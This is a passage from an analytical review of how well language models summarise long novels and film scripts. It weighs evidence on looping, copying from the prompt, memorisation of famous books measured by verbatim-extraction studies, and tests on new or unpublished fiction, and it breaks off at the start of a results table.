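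But size and age don't reliably predict looping across model families. Chen and Wang collected 360 structured responses from each of several models, using recommended settings. Qwen3-8B looped until it reached the length limit in 86 of them, while Gemma-2-9B, an older model of about the same size, did so in one. Pipis and colleagues found little looping in several models trained to follow instructions, but argue that it has returned with reasoning models, which learn to backtrack and recheck their work. They also found more looping on hard problems (51% for one small model) than on easy ones (13%). A stronger model may therefore start to loop only on harder tasks, such as summarising a whole novel.

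Input copying also persists. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models that Fang and colleagues tested, also copied more as prompts grew longer. Its answers became less accurate when it copied more, but its reasoning did not become longer, so it avoided using up its tokens on transcription.

Model size doesn't fully explain poor summaries either. Saxena and colleagues more than doubled Llama 3.1 8B's ROUGE-1 score on books by fine-tuning it, without changing its size, so some apparent weakness may come from a lack of training on the task.

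*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* evaluates summaries by models from early 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5. Its texts include long extracts from Chinese web novels, with reference summaries by human editors. The models used greedy decoding, the method most likely to produce loops, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Annotators rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it.

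For 24 of the novel extracts, people also wrote new summaries that could not have been in any model's training data. These scored 0.45 points higher than the average model summary for informativeness and 0.38 higher for faithfulness, but 0.08 lower for coherence and 0.03 lower for conciseness. Summaries with long loops or pages of copied text would have received very low marks for both coherence and conciseness, so such failures must have been rare in this sample, though the averages could hide a few.

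The study did not count loops or copied passages. Its closest measure was the proportion of different words within stretches of 50 tokens. Human summaries scored higher than model summaries in all five of its collections, which also cover news, science and law. The models also kept closer to the order of the source and shortened it less. A model that copied or repeated itself would show this pattern, but so would one that wrote plain, orderly prose with a limited vocabulary. Counting the copied and repeated sequences in these summaries would distinguish the two.

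## Does a better score without the text show memorisation?

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B both scored higher when they summarised a work from its title and year than when they had the full text. Saxena and colleagues took this as a sign of memorisation. Their inference combines two claims: that the models know the plots, and that the models rely on this knowledge even when the prompt contains the text.

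GPT-4o's score when given only the title is good evidence for the first claim. On scripts, it scored 11.68 on ROUGE-2. LED, which Saxena and colleagues had trained on film scripts and which received up to about 16,000 tokens of each script, scored 10.5. GPT-4o could hardly have matched more of the word pairs in the reference summaries than LED did without knowing who the characters are and what they do.

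Llama's title-only score on scripts is much weaker evidence of memorisation. That ROUGE-1 score, 25.36, is well below the 33.32 that TextRank got on MovieSum by copying sentences from the scripts. ROUGE-1 counts matches on common words such as "the" and "his", so a fluent but invented story might score about as well.

The second claim doesn't follow from either score, because recall alone cannot explain why both models did worse with the text.

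### Length, style and early drafts

One possibility is that the title-only summaries were closer in length to the references. The F1 version of ROUGE-1 works out as:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × matching words ÷ (words in the summary + words in the reference)

If a summary is shorter than its reference, adding text of the same quality raises the score. Saxena and colleagues report the lengths and prompts for the full-text summaries but not for the title-only ones, so readers cannot check whether the title-only prompt specified a different length.

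On scripts, a modest difference in length could explain why GPT-4o scored higher without the text. Its full-text summaries averaged 714 tokens and the references 878. If the same proportion of words had matched, full-text summaries of about 810 tokens would have scored 45.03, the same as the title-only summaries. On books, the full-text summaries would have had to grow from 734 tokens to about 1,260 to match the title-only score, which is much less plausible. However, Hicke and colleagues found that their models wrote shorter summaries without the text. If GPT-4o did the same, the difference in length probably lowered its title-only scores.

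Greater length cannot explain Llama's result. Its full-text summaries averaged 905 tokens for scripts and 1,037 for books, so they were already longer than the references. Only about one word in seven in the script summaries matched the reference, and about one in nine in the book summaries. The title-only summaries must have had quite different content.

Style could also help explain a better score without the text. A model given only a film's title probably draws on articles about the film and may write in their style, while one given the script is more likely to borrow the script's wording. The doctoral thesis *Abstractive Summarization of Long Narratives through Content Selection and Model Scaling* (Saxena, 2025) prints the MovieSum reference summary for *Black Panther*, which places one event "in a mid-credits scene", a phrase typical of Wikipedia. A summary that sounds like Wikipedia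 can therefore gain ROUGE points without being more accurate.

A film script may also be an early draft, while the reference describes the released version. If the director changed the ending, a model would score higher on it by recalling the film than by accurately summarising the draft. This mismatch is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap between the two prompts, because it affects only scripts, where the gap was smaller.

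### Scripts that fit the window and books that do not

The remaining possibility is that the models handled long input badly. If so, having the text should lower their scores more on books than on scripts, and it did. The table shows how many ROUGE-1 points each model lost when given the text, and how its scores changed between the two collections.

| ROUGE-1 points | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
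| Loss with the full text, scripts | 3.0 | 10.7 |
| Loss with the full text, books | 8.7 | 20.1 |
| Change in title-only score from scripts to books | −6.4 | +7.3 |
| Change in full-text score from scripts to books | −12.1 | −2.0 |

For GPT-4o, the gap widened because the full-text score fell further than the title-only score. Some fall is expected because BookSum is the harder collection. CachED BART, which reads the whole text whatever its length, scored 7.4 points lower on books than on scripts. GPT-4o's title-only score fell by about as much, but its full-text score fell nearly five points more than CachED BART's. This is consistent with the books' greater length causing GPT-4o extra trouble.

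Llama's gap widened mostly because its title-only score was higher for books. That fits better with memorisation, since BookSum consists of classics. Its full-text score hardly changed, perhaps because it was already about as low as the score for plain copying and had little room to fall. The wider gap therefore supports a different explanation for each model.

Truncation may account for part of the gap on books. The average book is slightly too long for the 128,000-token window, while even the longest test scripts seem to have only about 60,000 tokens. Saxena and colleagues do not explain what they did with the books that were too long, but they must have shortened them or left them out, because a model cannot process a prompt longer than its window.

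If truncation removed the end of the text, a book of average length would lose about 8% and the longest book in the collection about 80%. A few very long books can raise the average length considerably, so many of the others may not have been cut at all. Losing only the last chapters of a book could hardly explain a gap of 8.7 points.

The effect could be smaller still if the references were incomplete. The median BookSum reference in Saxena and colleagues' length table has exactly 1,024 tokens, which suggests that they cut longer references at that point. BookSum's summaries average 1,167 words, or more than 1,400 tokens. If the researchers scored models against the shortened references, a model would get little credit for describing the end of a long book anyway.

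Truncation cannot explain the results on scripts at all, where Llama lost 10.7 points although the text fitted.

### The same Llama with a different attention method

An experiment in Saxena's thesis provides the clearest evidence that Llama's low full-text scores come from poor handling of long input. It used MInference, which saves time by computing only the relations between tokens that it estimates to be most important. This method requires no further training, so the model's knowledge of films and books stays the same.

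With MInference, Llama 3.1 8B's ROUGE-1 score rose from 11.9 to 22.5 on scripts and from 13.3 to 19.7 on books. Its BERTScore rose by about 6 points on scripts and 7 on books. MInference closed about four fifths of the gap to the journal paper's title-only scores on scripts, and a third of the gap on books. A difference in memorisation cannot explain this improvement, because the model had memorised the same material with and without MInference.

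Surprisingly, a method that leaves out part of the computation does better than the full version. Saxena suggests that the method recovers useful connections between distant parts of the text. A fault in the original setup could also explain the result. In either case, the original full-text score underestimates what Llama can do with a script.

GPT-4o's full-text scores are uncertain too. The thesis gives its ROUGE-1 as 26.6 on scripts and 20.3 on books, while the journal paper gives 42.02 and 29.97. The test scripts and books appear to be the same, since CachED BART has identical scores in both. Neither explains the difference, which could come from a newer version of GPT-4o or from changed settings. On scripts, the difference is more than 15 points, about five times the 3-point gap between GPT-4o's title-only and full-text scores. A gap that small is weak evidence when the full-text score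 can vary so much.

### ROUGE and BERTScore disagree on MovieSum

Saxena also compared the two prompts on MovieSum, where which prompt scores higher depends on the measure. In each cell, the first number is the score with the title and year, and the second is the score with the script.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
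| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.37 / 20.3 | 6.64 / 5.1 | 55.99 / 58.88 | 47.87 / 46.7 | 51.55 / 52.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.73 / 11.53 | 2.84 / 1.85 | 44.52 / 53.49 | 37.74 / 37.82 | 40.69 / 43.99 |
| GPT-4o | 43.21 / 41.46 | 11.05 / 10.02 | 56.59 / 57.86 | 55.54 / 54.7 | 56.02 / 56.18 |

All three models scored higher on ROUGE when given only the title and year, but higher on BERTScore F1 when given the script. The difference in BERTScore F1 is over three points for Llama but too small to mean much for GPT-4o.

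Every model had higher BERTScore precision when it had the script, while recall (how much of the reference the summary covers) fell slightly or stayed the same. We would expect this if the models wrote shorter summaries that stayed closer to the story.

ROUGE is much more sensitive to length than BERTScore. In the test that used the opening of each script as its summary, doubling the extract from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised ROUGE-1 by 73% but BERTScore F1 by only 4%, from 46.23 to 47.98. If the models wrote shorter summaries when they had the script, their ROUGE scores would fall more than their BERTScores. The thesis does not give the lengths of these summaries, so this explanation is a guess.

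The summaries Llama wrote from the title alone scored lower on BERTScore than the first 512 tokens of the script. Their recall was especially low, at 37.74 compared with 43.59 for the extract. Llama may often have written very little, or declined to answer, when it did not know a film. Its higher ROUGE score without the script is therefore poor evidence that it had memorised the plots.

Truncation also complicates this comparison. Saxena cut scripts to 16,000 tokens "where necessary", but it is unclear whether this applied to all three models or only to GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose context window is that size. A model given only 16,000 tokens would see less than half of an average script, whereas one working from memory could describe the whole film. If GPT-4o received the shortened scripts, its score is surprisingly high, almost equal to its ScriptBase score with complete scripts. In that case,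 it might have filled in the second half from memory.

Saxena interprets the results more cautiously than the journal paper does, calling the task of separating memorisation from real understanding of the text "inherently complex". On ScriptBase and BookSum, the title-only summaries scored higher on both ROUGE and BERTScore. But on another collection the two measures gave opposite results, so the scores are a weak basis for a claim about memory.

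### Llama 3.1 70B with and without the script

Mahon and Lapata (2024), in *Screenwriter*, compared the two prompts on films from MovieSum, using measures that check facts as well as wording. They used Llama 3.1 70B, which is much larger than the 8B version. The model is now old and its scores are of historical interest, but the comparison shows how much the choice of measure matters.

| Measure | What it measures | Title only | Full script |
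|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Words shared with the reference | 43.46 | 42.39 |
| Fact recall | Share of the reference's facts that the summary includes | 43.04 | 52.73 |
| AlignScore | Agreement with the source | 53.11 | 68.59 |

Including the script seems to leave the ROUGE-1 score unchanged or slightly lower, but it increases fact recall. If a reference contained 50 facts, the title-only summary would include about 22 and the full-script summary about 26. Both prompts named the film, so the model could use its memory in either case. With the script, the model included facts that it had not recalled, or at least had not written down, when it had only the title.

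The other measures were mixed. PRISMA, which combines fact recall and fact precision, was higher with the script. Fact precision, the share of the summary's facts that the reference supports, was slightly higher without the script, as was SummaC, another automatic consistency check.

The prompts' different length instructions may also have affected the results. The title-only prompt asked for about 650 words, close to the MovieSum references' average of 717, while the full-script prompt set no length. If the model wrote more when it had the script, it had more room for facts, which would raise recall and could lower precision. The near tie on ROUGE-1 may also be partly because the title-only summaries were a suitable length.

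The 15-point gain on AlignScore is limited evidence that the script helped, because AlignScore does not penalise copying. A summary written from memory could also lose points for correctly describing a scene that was not in the draft. The gain in fact recall is stronger evidence, because copying random passages would not add many of the reference's facts. It also agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding that newer models usually wrote more complete summaries of famous books when they had the text.

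### Summarising scene by scene

Mahon and Lapata also tested whether splitting the text helps. Their system creates a screenplay automatically from a film's video. The model scored 38.87 on ROUGE-1 when it summarised the whole screenplay in one pass, and 46.48 when it summarised the scenes separately and then combined the results. The second score is three points higher than the title-only score, even though the screenplay was machine-made.

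Splitting the text mainly changes how much the model has to handle at once, not what it learned in training. If the one-pass summary had come entirely from memory, the model could have written the same summary either way, and the scores should have been about equal. The gain of 7.6 points therefore suggests that the model did worse in one pass because the input was so long.

This reasoning explains the low score, but not where the content of the better summary came from. A long prompt could interfere with the model's recall as well as its reading, and a single scene may let it recognise the film and remember the rest. Summarising in stages can also produce a longer final summary, which would raise ROUGE by itself.

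A third version, which split the screenplay into equal chunks instead of scenes, could have helped to isolate the effect of length. But the table gives it exactly the same ROUGE and PRISMA scores as the one-pass version. Two different procedures are unlikely to produce identical scores, so this may be a mistake. If the scores are correct, shorter input alone did not help, and the gain came from splitting the text at scene breaks.

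Mahon and Lapata also report that the model repeated itself when they asked for a longer summary from the title alone. The prompt contained no long text that could have caused this. The model may have run out of stored information about the work and continued writing anyway. This supports the view that some repetition comes from text generation, and it means that asking for more words does not necessarily produce more of the information a model has stored.

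### What a title-only baseline can measure

A title-only baseline shows how high a model can score without reading the text. GPT-4o scored 45.03 on ROUGE-1 with only the title and 42.02 with the full script, so the full-script score is no evidence that it read any of the script. Researchers who test models on famous works should report this baseline, just as they report the score for copying the opening of the text.

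The title-only baseline cannot show how the model produced its full-text summary. Suppose a reference summary describes ten equally important events. With only the title, a model recalls the first five, and with the text it reports the last five. Both summaries cover half of the reference and might get the same score, although they share no events. Averaging scores over a whole collection makes such differences even harder to see.

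The comparison would be more informative if both prompts named the work and asked for the same length, so that the text was the only difference. Researchers could also score each title-only summary against the reference summary of a different film. This would show how many points a model gets just for writing a fluent plot summary, and only the score above that level would count as knowledge of the film. Works absent from the training data would provide another check.

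Differences between drafts and released films complicate scoring, but they could help to trace where a summary came from. Suppose a model receives a draft in which the hero survives, but the hero dies in the released film. If the summary describes the death, the model probably recalled it. If the hero survives in the summary, the model was following the script.

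## Do copied passages come from the supplied text or from training?

Saxena and colleagues reported copied passages and signs of memorisation in summaries by Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o. The copied passages don't prove memorisation, because a model can copy from a book in its prompt without having memorised any of it. Only words that were not in the prompt are evidence of memorisation.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model whose training data is public, 50 tokens from a Wikipedia article and told it to repeat them word for word. The model did so for 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and for 70.6% of 3,000 passages from articles written after that data was collected. The first figure alone might have been mistaken for evidence of memorisation on a huge scale, but the model was just as successful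 with passages it could not have memorised in training.

The model was told to copy, but about three times in ten its output didn't match the text exactly. A passage that differs slightly from the supplied text may therefore still have been copied from it. The test doesn't show whether memorised text is easier to copy, because the model had probably memorised very few of these passages.

### Tracing a copied passage

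Saxena and colleagues did not test where the copied passages came from. With the prompts and outputs, a researcher could trace a passage in four steps:

1. Search the supplied text, meaning exactly what the model received, and ignore differences in spacing, dashes and quotation marks. With chunk-and-merge, search the prompt for that particular step. If the passage is there, input copying is enough to explain it.
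2. If it isn't there, search the complete book. A passage that occurs only after the point where the software cut the text off cannot have come from the prompt.
3. Compare other editions and translations, as well as study guides. If the passage follows a translation that the prompt did not contain, the model learned it in training. Spelling is a weaker clue, because a model can change "Mom" to "Mum" without having learned the British edition.
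4. Withhold the text and ask again, giving the model only the title or the words just before the passage. If it produces the passage, it can recall it.

For example, a model's summary of *The Great Gatsby* might contain the whole passage in which the narrator calls Tom and Daisy Buchanan careless people who "smashed up things and creatures". The novel has about 60,000 tokens. If the software kept only the first 16,000, a search of the supplied text would not find the passage, but a search of the complete book would find it in the last chapter, far beyond the cut-off. The model must then have learned the words in training, though perhaps from a page of famous quotations rather than from the novel.

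If the summary has an ellipsis where the supplied edition has a full stop, the passage might come from another edition that has the ellipsis. One punctuation mark is too little evidence to identify an edition, but the cut-off already rules out the prompt as the source.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculated figures for the last step with Llama 1 13B in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. Given the text up to the word "retreated", the model had a 14.31% chance, or about one in seven, of producing the next 50 tokens exactly.

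If the prompt had contained the whole novel, the first search would have found the passage, so input copying could explain it. Llama's ability to recite the passage would show only that recall was possible. Input copying would still be the simpler explanation, because it requires nothing beyond the prompt.

### How researchers measure verbatim recall

The usual test for memorisation takes 100 consecutive tokens from a book, gives the model the first 50 and compares its continuation with the other 50. In the older version, the model writes one continuation by greedy decoding, and only an exact match counts. Llama 1 13B fails this version on the *Gatsby* passage because its continuation ends with an ellipsis instead of a full stop.

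The newer version measures the probability of the exact continuation:

Probability of the continuation = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the correct first token after the opening, p₂ the probability of the correct second token after that, and so on. Researchers can find this number by running all 100 tokens through the model once and reading off the 50 probabilities, rather than generating thousands of continuations.

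Because the formula multiplies 50 numbers, small differences per token have a large effect.

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of all 50 | Average number of attempts per exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 194 |
| 0.87 | 0.0009 | about 1,060 |
| 0.50 | 0.0000000000000009 | about 1.1 quadrillion |

The table assumes the same probability for every token. When the probabilities vary, the relevant average is the geometric mean (the 50th root of their product), which a single unlikely token can pull down. If 49 tokens have a probability of 1 and one has a probability of 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.98, but the chance of an exact copy is 1%.

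### Two hundred books and fourteen models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 200 books and 14 models in more than 3,000 experiments. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers chose 100 of the books at random. The others were popular books, obscure books, and books by authors who had sued Meta.

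A new 100-token test started every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping tests for *The Great Gatsby* alone. A continuation counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its text, counted in characters, that falls within at least one extracted continuation.

Most books had coverage below 2%, even in Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most. But that model had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book (96.3% coverage). The table shows how coverage changes when the test requires a higher probability, for *Harry Potter* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued.

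| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | Coverage at 10% or more | Coverage at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
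| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on Books3, so a model can't necessarily recite a book that was in its training data. Models of similar size also differ widely. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B.

In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of the whole first *Harry Potter* book when given the book's first few words. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Researchers have also obtained long passages of books from some models that companies offer to the public.

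To check that their method was not counting lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues ran it on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage came near the threshold. In Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, every other continuation had a probability below one in a quadrillion. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The only passages it could reproduce were famous quotations in the book, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

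A model may recite a passage because it saw the passage quoted online, so recitation is not always evidence that the model trained on the book. The seven largest models, which came from several companies, had memorised the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both regions contain lines widely quoted online.

The length of the opening also matters, as Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token openings to nearly 80% with 800-token ones. This limits what a researcher can conclude from withholding the text, because a model that fails to continue a passage from a short opening might still recall it when given much more of the book, as in a full-text prompt.

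### What this implies for Llama's copied passages

Most of the passages that Saxena and colleagues noticed in Llama 3.1 8B's summaries were probably copied from the supplied text. Cooper and colleagues found that the 8B model had memorised much less than the 70B one, and they tested only base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Saxena and colleagues' prompt has a chat format, which suggests that they used the instruction-following version.

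That difference matters because instruction training seems to suppress recitation. *Memorization* tested Llama 3.1 70B on nine books from Project Gutenberg, prompting it with openings of 500 tokens. For *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the base model's typical 30-token continuation matched the book perfectly. The instruction-trained version scored close to zero on all nine books. It still stored the text, since further training brought its score for *Alice* back to about 90%. Even so, a small instruction-trained model is unlikely to have recited many long passages while summarising.

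The argument is weaker for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released its weights and none of these studies measured how much of the BookSum novels it can reproduce from training.

### Near-verbatim and short matches

Exact matching misses passages that a model recites with even one comma changed. The near-verbatim study by Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five tokens in 50 to be added, removed or replaced, then summed the probabilities of all the versions it found within that limit. For the *Gatsby* passage, three versions had probabilities of 14.77%, 14.31% and 6.71%, or 35.79% together. The full search found versions with a combined probability of at least 71.6%, five times that of the exact text.

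Estimating such totals by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead used a search that keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, which takes about as much computation as 20 attempts. The search can miss some versions, so its totals are minimums.

OLMo 2 32B could reproduce 1.42% of Wikipedia passages exactly, and 2.57% when small changes were allowed. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, allowing such changes added 1,606 passages, of which 1,289 had a probability of zero in their exact form. One typical difference was a space after a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from several editions, or only that writers vary such details.

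A search for a copied passage in the supplied text needs to allow the same small changes, or a slightly altered copy of that text will look like recall from training.

Short matches cause the opposite error, overstating memorisation, because a model can often guess a few words correctly. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data with 5,000 from later articles. The base model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, calculated from the later passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent recall could have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the match rate fell to 0.74% and the false-positive rate to 0.04%. The only later passage that matched turned out to contain text from the training data.

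The same study separates what a model has memorised from what it is likely to write. Llama 3.1 70B gave the text of *The Da Vinci Code* much higher probabilities than it gave a later novel by the same author. By that comparison, it had memorised 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some memorised passages were so improbable that producing one would take several times the age of the universe, even at a thousand attempts a second. Memorisation of that kind cannot explain a passage that appears in a single summary.

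### Popular books and repeated text

In *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models*, Karamolegkou, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how much text models could reproduce verbatim from bestsellers published between 1930 and 2010. They gave open models the first 50 tokens of each book and asked GPT-3.5 and Claude directly for the opening. Larger models reproduced more text, and matches were longer for more popular books, measured by number of editions and reviews on the website Goodreads.

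Karamolegkou and colleagues measured copying by the longest common subsequence, which also counts common words that any two pages of English share in the same order, so part of each score does not reflect memorisation. They did not test books that could not have been in the models' training data, which would have shown how large that part was. The models they tested are now several generations old, but *Memorization* later found a similar link with reader ratings.

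The link could come from repetition online, but popular books might also be written in a way that is easier to learn. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of repetition directly by training their own models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They took passages from popular and obscure Gutenberg books, among other texts, and randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data.

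In these experiments, memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training data. A text that appeared once in 100 billion tokens was memorised more strongly than the same text appearing once in 500 billion. Models could also forget passages that appeared only early in training. The repeated passages were chosen at random, so their style cannot explain the effect. Repetition is therefore a likely reason models can recite famous books.

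### Reciting a book and summarising it

Karamolegkou and colleagues point out that a person can remember what *Pride and Prejudice* is about without having memorised it. GPT-3.5 did something similar when they asked it for the opening of Stieg Larsson's *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*. It gave the first sentence correctly, then followed it with an explanation that Henrik Vanger receives a pressed flower every year. In the book, the next sentence says that this was his eighty-second birthday.

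When Karamolegkou and colleagues asked for the novel's second line, the model wrote that "this year he had turned eighty-two". They took this as a sign that a more specific prompt had led it to reproduce memorised text. But the line gets the fact right without matching the wording they print from the novel, which is better evidence that the model remembered the plot than that it remembered the text word for word.

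Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) make the related point that a model tested on filling in a missing character's name may recognise the book without having memorised its text.

Reciting a book also requires different abilities from summarising it. When a model recites, the preceding words are a strong cue for the next one, and it never has to decide which events matter. To summarise a novel, it has to select a few dozen events, connect them and describe them in new words. Llama 3.1 70B's recitation of *Harry Potter* is remarkable, but it isn't evidence that the model could write a good page about the plot.

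The abilities to recite a book's text and to describe its plot still tend to occur together, because a famous book has many copies of its text and many accounts of its plot online. A model that can recite long stretches of a novel has therefore probably learned something about the story. Knowledge of the plot is weaker evidence that a model can recite the text, because the model could have learned the plot from reviews alone.

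A model's recall of plot and its recall of exact wording probably differ most for film scripts, because people often retell a film's plot but rarely quote its scene descriptions. If a summary of a well-known film contains a long scene description that matches the script word for word, the model most likely copied it from the prompt, even if it recalled the rest of the plot from training.

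## Tests on new, unpublished and altered books

A model cannot recall the plot of a book that was not in its training data, so tests on new and unpublished books can help separate recall from reading. In the best comparison, a model summarises both famous and new books, each once with the full text and once with only the title. The table gives invented scores for four imaginary models, assuming that both groups of books are equally hard to summarise. Each score is the percentage of a book's main events that the summary reports correctly.

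| Imaginary model | Famous books, title only | Famous books, full text | New books, title only | New books, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls plots and ignores the text | 60 | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Reads well and has no need of recall | 60 | 80 | 5 | 80 |
| Mixes recall and reading | 60 | 80 | 5 | 60 |
| Reads long texts badly | 60 | 40 | 5 | 40 |

The second and third models score the same on famous books, so a test limited to classics cannot distinguish them. When given the text of a new book, the second still scores 80, but the third drops to 60 because it cannot use memory of the plot to fill in what it missed in the text. Without the text, the fourth model does better on famous books, as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B did. With the text, it scores 40 on both famous and new books, so it is not using recall.

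The third model's 20-point drop measures the help it gets from memory only if the two groups of books really are equally hard. Researchers can allow for a difference by giving the same books to a control, such as human readers or a program with no memory of either group:

Contribution of memory = (model's score on famous books − its score on new books) − (control's score on famous books − its score on new books)

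If the control scored 85 on the famous books and 75 on the new ones, memory would account for 10 of the 20 points. None of the studies below ran all four parts with summaries. Most used only new texts, so they show how well a model reads but not how much memory helps it with a famous book.

### Checking summaries of new novels

Chang and colleagues had people judge the coherence of summaries of 100 new books, but only someone who has read a book can judge whether its summary is accurate. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) therefore recruited 14 people who had read one or more of 26 books published in 2023 or 2024, which averaged about 121,000 tokens. Five models summarised each book by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers labelled each claim for accuracy and, where they could, quoted evidence from the book. Checking the five summaries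 of one book took about 11 hours and cost $200.

| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.66% | 7.06% | 2.03% | 0.26% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.55% | 15.53% | 4.54% | 1.38% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78.16% | 11.41% | 7.62% | 2.82% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72.07% | 13.01% | 10.52% | 4.41% |
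| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 70.04% | 16.72% | 10.46% | 2.78% |

These models are now several generations old, but at least 70% of what each of them wrote about these novels was correct, which would be very unlikely if they could only recall plots. Claude 3 Opus was the most faithful and could take the average book in a single chunk, so long input did not prevent accurate summaries. But chunk size varied with the model, so the table cannot show whether larger chunks helped.

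The percentages also don't account for omissions. A summary that accurately described only the first three chapters would score 100%. The readers often complained that key events were missing, and Kim and colleagues found that even Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo gave too much space to the ends of books. Later studies of whole novels found a similar tendency. These books are so new that the models are unlikely to be recalling published summaries, so uneven use of the text is the better explanation.

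A few errors involved information from outside the book. One summary called *Wildfire* the first novel in its series. The reader objected that the book does not mention this and is actually the second. The claim may have come from partly memorised information about the series, or the model may have made it up.

Kim and colleagues also tried to automate the checking. Their best method gave Claude 3 Opus the whole book and one claim at a time, but its F1 score for detecting unfaithful claims was only 47.5. Repeating the test on newer models therefore means paying readers again. The closest evidence for models of 2026 comes from Hicke and colleagues, who found that few sentences in summaries of novels failed to match a chapter. Their test is looser because a sentence can match a chapter and still misreport it.

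### True and false claims about new novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested comprehension without asking for a summary. Its test, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, 63 of them from 2023 and 2024. Each pair has a true claim and a nearly identical false one. People who had read the books wrote or edited the claims.

One example on the NoCha website comes from the novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that a character called Nusis cannot work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the "key" is really a cure for a poison.

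The model receives the whole book with one claim at a time. The claims come in pairs, and the model gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. Random guessing would score 25%, and always answering "true" would score zero. GPT-4o did best with 55.8%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 48.1%. All five open models scored below 25%. Only 63 of the pairs come from the four classics in the test, so remembering their plots cannot have raised any score by more than a few points.

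Human readers did far better. Karpinska and colleagues had other readers of six of the books check 152 claims, and these readers agreed with the original labels on 148 (97.4%). GPT-4o judged 76.7% of single claims correctly, a fairer comparison than its score on pairs.

NoCha also provides direct evidence that surrounding text can harm comprehension. Karpinska and colleagues tested models on claims about stories from four short-story collections, giving them either the whole collection or only the relevant story. Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 points lower with the whole collection, while the Gemini models' scores hardly changed. The claims were the same in both conditions, so neither their difficulty nor the model's knowledge of the stories can explain the drop.

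Training can help a model with a new novel even when the plot was not in its training data. The six commercial models averaged 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on fantasy and other speculative fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that real-world knowledge helps with realistic settings, though they warn that the claims may also be harder for some kinds of book.

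These scores are also out of date. *CLIPPER* (2025) describes small models that became much better at checking claims about books after being trained on artificial ones. The best of them scored higher than OpenAI's o1-mini on NoCha but well below the larger o1.

### Stories that nobody had published

A newly published novel may already have reviews online, so *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 25 short stories, each under 10,000 tokens, from nine writers who had never put them online. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarised the stories, and the writers judged the summaries of their own work. The longer stories did not fit in Llama's context window, so it summarised them by chunk-and-merge.

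Subbiah and colleagues checked that the stories were unfamiliar by measuring perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to a text's tokens. A smaller Llama 2 model had a perplexity of 1.3 on the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, so the mean probability was about 0.77. Its perplexity on the unpublished stories was between 9.2 and 21.6, so the mean probability was at most about 0.11.

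| Model | Full marks for coverage | Full marks for faithfulness | Full marks for coherence | Four-word sequences also in the story | Average longest copied passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
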